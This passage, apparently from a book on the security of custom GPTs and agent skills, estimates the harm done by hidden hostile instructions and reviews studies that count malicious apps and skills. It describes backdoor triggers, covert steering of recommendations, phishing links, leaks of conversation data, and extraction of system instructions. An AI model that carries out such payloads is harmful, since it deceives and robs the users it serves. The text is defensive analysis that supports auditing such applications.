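Users can normally obtain only the transcript review, because the configuration belongs to the builder. They can copy a conversation into another application, although doing so also shares the conversation with that application. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists three levels of access: chatting with a GPT, viewing its settings and editing it. People who open a GPT through a public link or the store can only chat. Within a company's workspace, the builder can also let colleagues view the settings. If the housing company's assistant is a GPT made by an employee, another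 employee may therefore be able to have its configuration reviewed, but a tenant who receives a public link cannot.

Even a successful review applies only to the version the reviewer saw. A builder who still has editing rights can change the live version of a published GPT. OpenAI may automatically check a GPT before allowing wider sharing, but it does not show users the text it checks.

Rules files and downloaded skills are an exception because the user has the files. A programmer can have a separate model review them before installing them, provided that the model cannot act on the text. The review does not cover code on an outside server.

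A user who can't see the configuration can test the answer instead of the application. Asking for a neutral comparison table, as in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, makes some steering easier to see. The user can also put the original question to an application without the builder's instructions, preferably leaving out the first answer because it might influence the second. Answers can differ by chance even without steering, and two applications built on the same model can make the same mistake, so the comparison can only show where to look more closely.

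## How much harm each payload can do

Users who notice a payload have a chance to stop it, but how well it hides is only one of the factors that determine its harm. Others are how many people use the application, how often they meet the trigger and how much each of them can lose. A simple product combines them:

expected harm = N × t × s × a × L

Here N is the number of people exposed to the application, t is the chance that a given person meets the trigger (1 for an always-on instruction), and s is the attack success rate. The variable a is the chance that the user acts on the result, or fails to stop a payload that needs no action, and L is the average loss per event. Each chance applies only to the people who reached that step, so a is a share of those who received the payload, not of all users.

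Because the factors multiply, a very small one can offset a large one. The backdoor in the housing company's sorter might work every time, but if only 20 of 10,000 messages concern bicycle storage, t is 0.002. A rare trigger can still cause great harm if L is large, as it would be if one of those 20 messages reported a fire.

### One thousand shoppers

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues supplies every factor except L. Take 1,000 shoppers as N. The instructions to persuade were always active, so t is 1. The experiment did not separate s from a, but it measured their combined effect as the rise in sponsored choices. On the search page, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, so:

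active persuasion: 1,000 × (0.612 − 0.224) = 388 more sponsored choices

concealed persuasion: 1,000 × (0.407 − 0.224) = 183 more sponsored choices

Sampling error could change either rise by about 60 choices. Part of each rise may also come from replacing the search page with a chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the rises are 344 and 138 choices.

The loss per redirected choice is unknown. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so many participants may have liked theirs as much as the book they would otherwise have chosen. If each redirected choice cost a shopper $2 on average, 1,000 shoppers would lose a total of $776 with active persuasion and $366 with concealed persuasion.

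Concealment roughly halves the harm per shopper, but it may increase the number of shoppers reached (N) by keeping the application in the store longer. The concealed version would have to reach 2.1 times as many shoppers to do as much harm in total. This is plausible because it would cause few more complaints than the search page. The published figures imply that about 12% of those who used the search page reported bias, compared with 14.6% under concealed persuasion, so a platform that monitored complaints could barely tell the two apart.

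### Losses without a common scale

The formula gives its result in whatever unit L has. Dollars work for books and flights, but there is no agreed way to weigh unwanted books against a leaked medical file. A leak also can't be undone the way a purchase can be refunded. The formula can compare two ways of steering shoppers, but to rank steering against a leak, someone has to decide how much privacy is worth, which no experiment can settle.

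Even when every loss is in money, the total doesn't show how the loss is spread. Ten thousand people losing one euro each adds up to the same total as one person losing 10,000 euros, but only the larger loss might leave someone unable to pay the rent.

Averages can also mislead if the people most likely to follow bad advice have the most to lose. Suppose half the users of a loan adviser are financially secure. Of these, 10% take a bad loan and lose 100 euros each. The other half are in financial trouble, and 50% of them take the loan and lose 1,000 euros each. The expected loss per user is:

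(0.10 × 100 + 0.50 × 1,000) ÷ 2 = 255 euros

Multiplying the average chance of taking the loan (30%) by the plain average of the two losses (550 euros) gives 165 euros, which is too low. L has to be the average loss among the people who take the loan.

### The payloads compared

| Payload | What the victim can lose | Does the user have to act? | Can anyone undo it? | Who else can suffer | Visibility | Evidence |
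|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False label or fact | A correct decision | Yes, unless software acts on the label | Yes, if someone finds the error in time | People the decision concerns | Very low | Experiments on models |
| Steered recommendation | Money, or a better choice | Yes | Often for a purchase, rarely for a loan | Competing sellers | Low | Experiments on models and people |
| Slanted political answer | Balanced information | Only by believing it | Partly, through a later correction | Other voters | Low with a topic trigger, high if always on | Real incidents, with unknown effects on opinion |
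| Undisclosed advertisement | Money, or a better choice | Yes, by buying | Often | Competing sellers | The words are visible, but their purpose often is not | Experiments on people |
| Link to a harmful page | A password or an account | Yes | A new password helps, but stolen data stays stolen | Contacts of the account's owner | Moderate | Experiments on models, demonstrations |
| Code with a security flaw | Data the program holds | Yes, by using the code | A repair stops further theft only | Everyone whose data the program holds | Low | Experiments on models and programmers |
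| Destructive code or hostile package | Files, keys or control of a computer | Usually, but an agent may run it unasked | Files only from a backup; keys can be replaced | Employers and customers | Low until the damage appears | Experiments and real incidents |
| Leak through an image | Conversation data | No | No | People the conversation mentions | Almost none | Demonstrations |
| Leak through a tool call or code runner | Conversations, files and email | Sometimes, by approving the call | No, except by replacing passwords and keys | Correspondents and clients | Anything from a dialog to nothing | Demonstrations with custom GPTs, real hostile skills |

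The experiments with people mostly involve small losses, such as ending up with a second-choice novel. L may be largest for leaks of medical or financial data, but s and a are unknown for these leaks because the evidence from custom GPTs consists of demonstrations without success rates.

Chen and colleagues tested some payloads on the same four models between December 2025 and March 2026, so their values of s can be compared directly. The average success rates were 0.927 for false "safe" verdicts, 0.945 for a phishing link, and 0.887 and 0.575 for two code flaws. Differences of this size matter less than differences in N and L, which can vary between applications by factors of thousands.

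### Malicious applications in the stores

Estimating N for a whole store requires knowing how many hostile applications it contains and how many people use them. Published counts of "malicious" applications can't be used for this, because they combine applications that help their users do something forbidden, such as writing phishing emails, and so endanger other people, with applications that harm their own users. Only the second kind resembles the hidden instructions in the experiments.

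Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected data on 786,036 applications from six stores and classified 15,996 as having malicious intent. They put an application in this class if both a model and a list of "toxic" words flagged its instructions. The most common words included "intimate", "love", "fight" and "power", and most of the flagged material was sexual, violent or profane. On FlowGPT, where many builders publish their instructions, they classified 54% of the applications they examined as malicious, compared with 3% in OpenAI's store. They also found 616 applications that would help users with bad intentions by producing malware, phishing messages, disinformation or similar material when asked.

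Two of their other measures are more closely related to user harm, but both are rough. About 35% of the 42,892 applications they could check had instructions that matched the public description poorly, often because details differed or were missing. They also concluded that 29% of the connections to outside services collected more sensitive data than the privacy policy declared. The US National Park Service's service had the most such data types, based on terms such as "video", "passport" and "longitude". These terms may describe what the service offers rather than what it takes from users.

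*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 95% of 14,904 custom GPTs lacked adequate protection. The researchers played hostile users who tried, for example, to get each GPT to write phishing material, and 91% of the GPTs did. The tests measured how easily a user can misuse a GPT, but not whether any of the GPTs would try to deceive a user who asked for something harmless. OpenAI's ordinary models also failed some of the tests, so the GPTs' builders did not cause all of the weakness.

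*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds of application more clearly. The researchers tracked 755,297 custom GPTs between March and October 2024 and identified 2,051 that broke OpenAI's rules, judging by their names, descriptions and example prompts. This method finds GPTs that openly offer a forbidden service. Separately, the researchers found 446 GPTs, about one in 1,700, that put their own users at risk by displaying a web address that at least four security companies considered malicious. One builder had published 21 of them, with descriptions that promised high profits and arrows that pointed to a link, which forwarded visitors to a suspected phishing site. Another builder's 80 GPTs displayed the address of a suspected malware site, and users had interacted with GPTs linked to that site 139,435 times.

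The malicious addresses in these two cases were on the GPT's page, next to the builder's name, so they do not show that the GPT's instructions were hostile. The count also depends heavily on the threshold for calling an address malicious. Shen and colleagues classified 50 of 26,275 addresses (0.2%) as malicious. Hou and colleagues, who accepted the verdict of a single security company, classified 6.7% of 7,623 addresses as malicious. Google's list of unsafe sites contained three of the addresses in the first study and none of those in the second.

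Some direct evidence of inserted advertising comes from a test conversation in which one GPT contacted an outside service to fetch an advertisement to show the user. Shen and colleagues call this a typical way for builders to earn money from GPTs, but they do not say how many builders do it or whether those builders label the advertisements.

### Why hidden instructions escape the count

To count hostile instructions reliably, researchers would have to read the instructions. Hou and colleagues obtained them for only 7.3% of the applications in their collection, and for 3.5% of those in OpenAI's store. Shen and colleagues could not analyze them because, in the store's data, they were visible only to the builder. They acknowledge that they would have missed a GPT with an innocent description and no visible suspicious address, which is what a careful attacker would build.

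Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, got 98.8% of 10,000 custom GPTs to reveal their instructions. An outside audit of the GPT store might therefore be possible, but that success rate reflects how poorly ordinary builders protect their instructions. A builder hiding a hostile instruction has more reason to guard against extraction.

Testing an application from the outside is a poor substitute, because random questions, like the housing company's spot checks, can easily miss a rare trigger.

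Intent is hard to establish even when the configuration is readable. Among the 10,000 GPTs that Wei and Xue studied, 1,568 used outside services, and 738 of these sent users' queries to them. A search service needs the query to work, so this figure is weak evidence of theft. Only eight GPTs collected personal data, such as email addresses, that their stated purpose did not require. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,286 GPTs and found that about 35% of the data fields they sent to outside services could carry sensitive or identifying information. Only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies fully disclosed this. The study also found that many builders misunderstood their privacy responsibilities, so carelessness probably explains much of the missing disclosure, but a careless builder's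 GPT can look the same from the outside as a dishonest builder's.

### Malicious skills

Skills are easier to study, because anyone can download them and read their instructions. Even so, measurements from 2026 differ widely.

Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, call that number a lower bound. Their software had flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious, which left 4,130 unconfirmed after they had run each one for up to a minute. They then examined 413 of these by hand. They judged that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed and that 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off in time. Applied to all 4,130, these shares give:

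missed attacks: 0.019 × 4,130 ≈ 78

skills with dormant triggers: 0.932 × 4,130 ≈ 3,849

The collection contained about 235 malicious skills (one in 420) if all the dormant triggers are harmless, and about 4,080 (one in 24) if all of them are harmful. The true number is probably much closer to the lower figure, since ordinary programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions. But two of the confirmed malicious skills did stay dormant until someone supplied a codeword.

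Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces and separated tools for attacking others from skills that harm the person who installs them. Of the 211 skills they confirmed, 80 were offensive tools and 131, about one in 1,000 of those scanned, attacked their own users. Of those 131, 82 posed as something harmless, and most of these escaped the existing scanners the researchers tried. The researchers set their detector to avoid false alarms, so it probably missed some too.

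Single campaigns can produce much higher shares. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report by Cisco that one campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, and that these made up roughly 20% of its skills. But ClawHub had 18,412 skills on 9 March 2026, according to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). Eight hundred is only about 4% of that, so the 20% presumably dates from when the marketplace was smaller.

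The security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills in an older copy of ClawHub (*Technical Report*, 2026). It did not have time to check every skill its software flagged, and it counted renamed copies separately. *MalSkillBench* (2026) concludes that its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub reflect a few large campaigns, mostly familiar software abuse such as stealing passwords and keys. A few attackers who upload many skills can thus raise the percentage of a marketplace's skills that are malicious without necessarily reaching many users.

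Automatic scanners give the highest but least reliable figures. Holzbauer and colleagues, who collected 238,180 skills, found that scanners flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of the skills they checked. Of 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five. A flagged skill can look alarming by itself but normal in context, as when a skill that handles passwords is part of a password manager. When the researchers reviewed 2,887 flagged cases together with the software projects they belonged to, only 15, or 0.52%, still seemed suspicious.

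That check left out ClawHub, where the large campaigns took place, because skills there had no surrounding project to examine. The 0.52% is a share of certain flagged skills elsewhere, not of all skills. The check also covered only part of each project, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a hostile skill.

None of these counts measures how many people the malicious skills reached. Holzbauer and colleagues give download figures for some skills that an outsider could have taken over because their owners had abandoned the accounts that hosted them. These skills were not known to be malicious. The median was 25 downloads and the highest was 2,032, so a payload could have reached about 80 times as many people through the most downloaded skill as through the median one.
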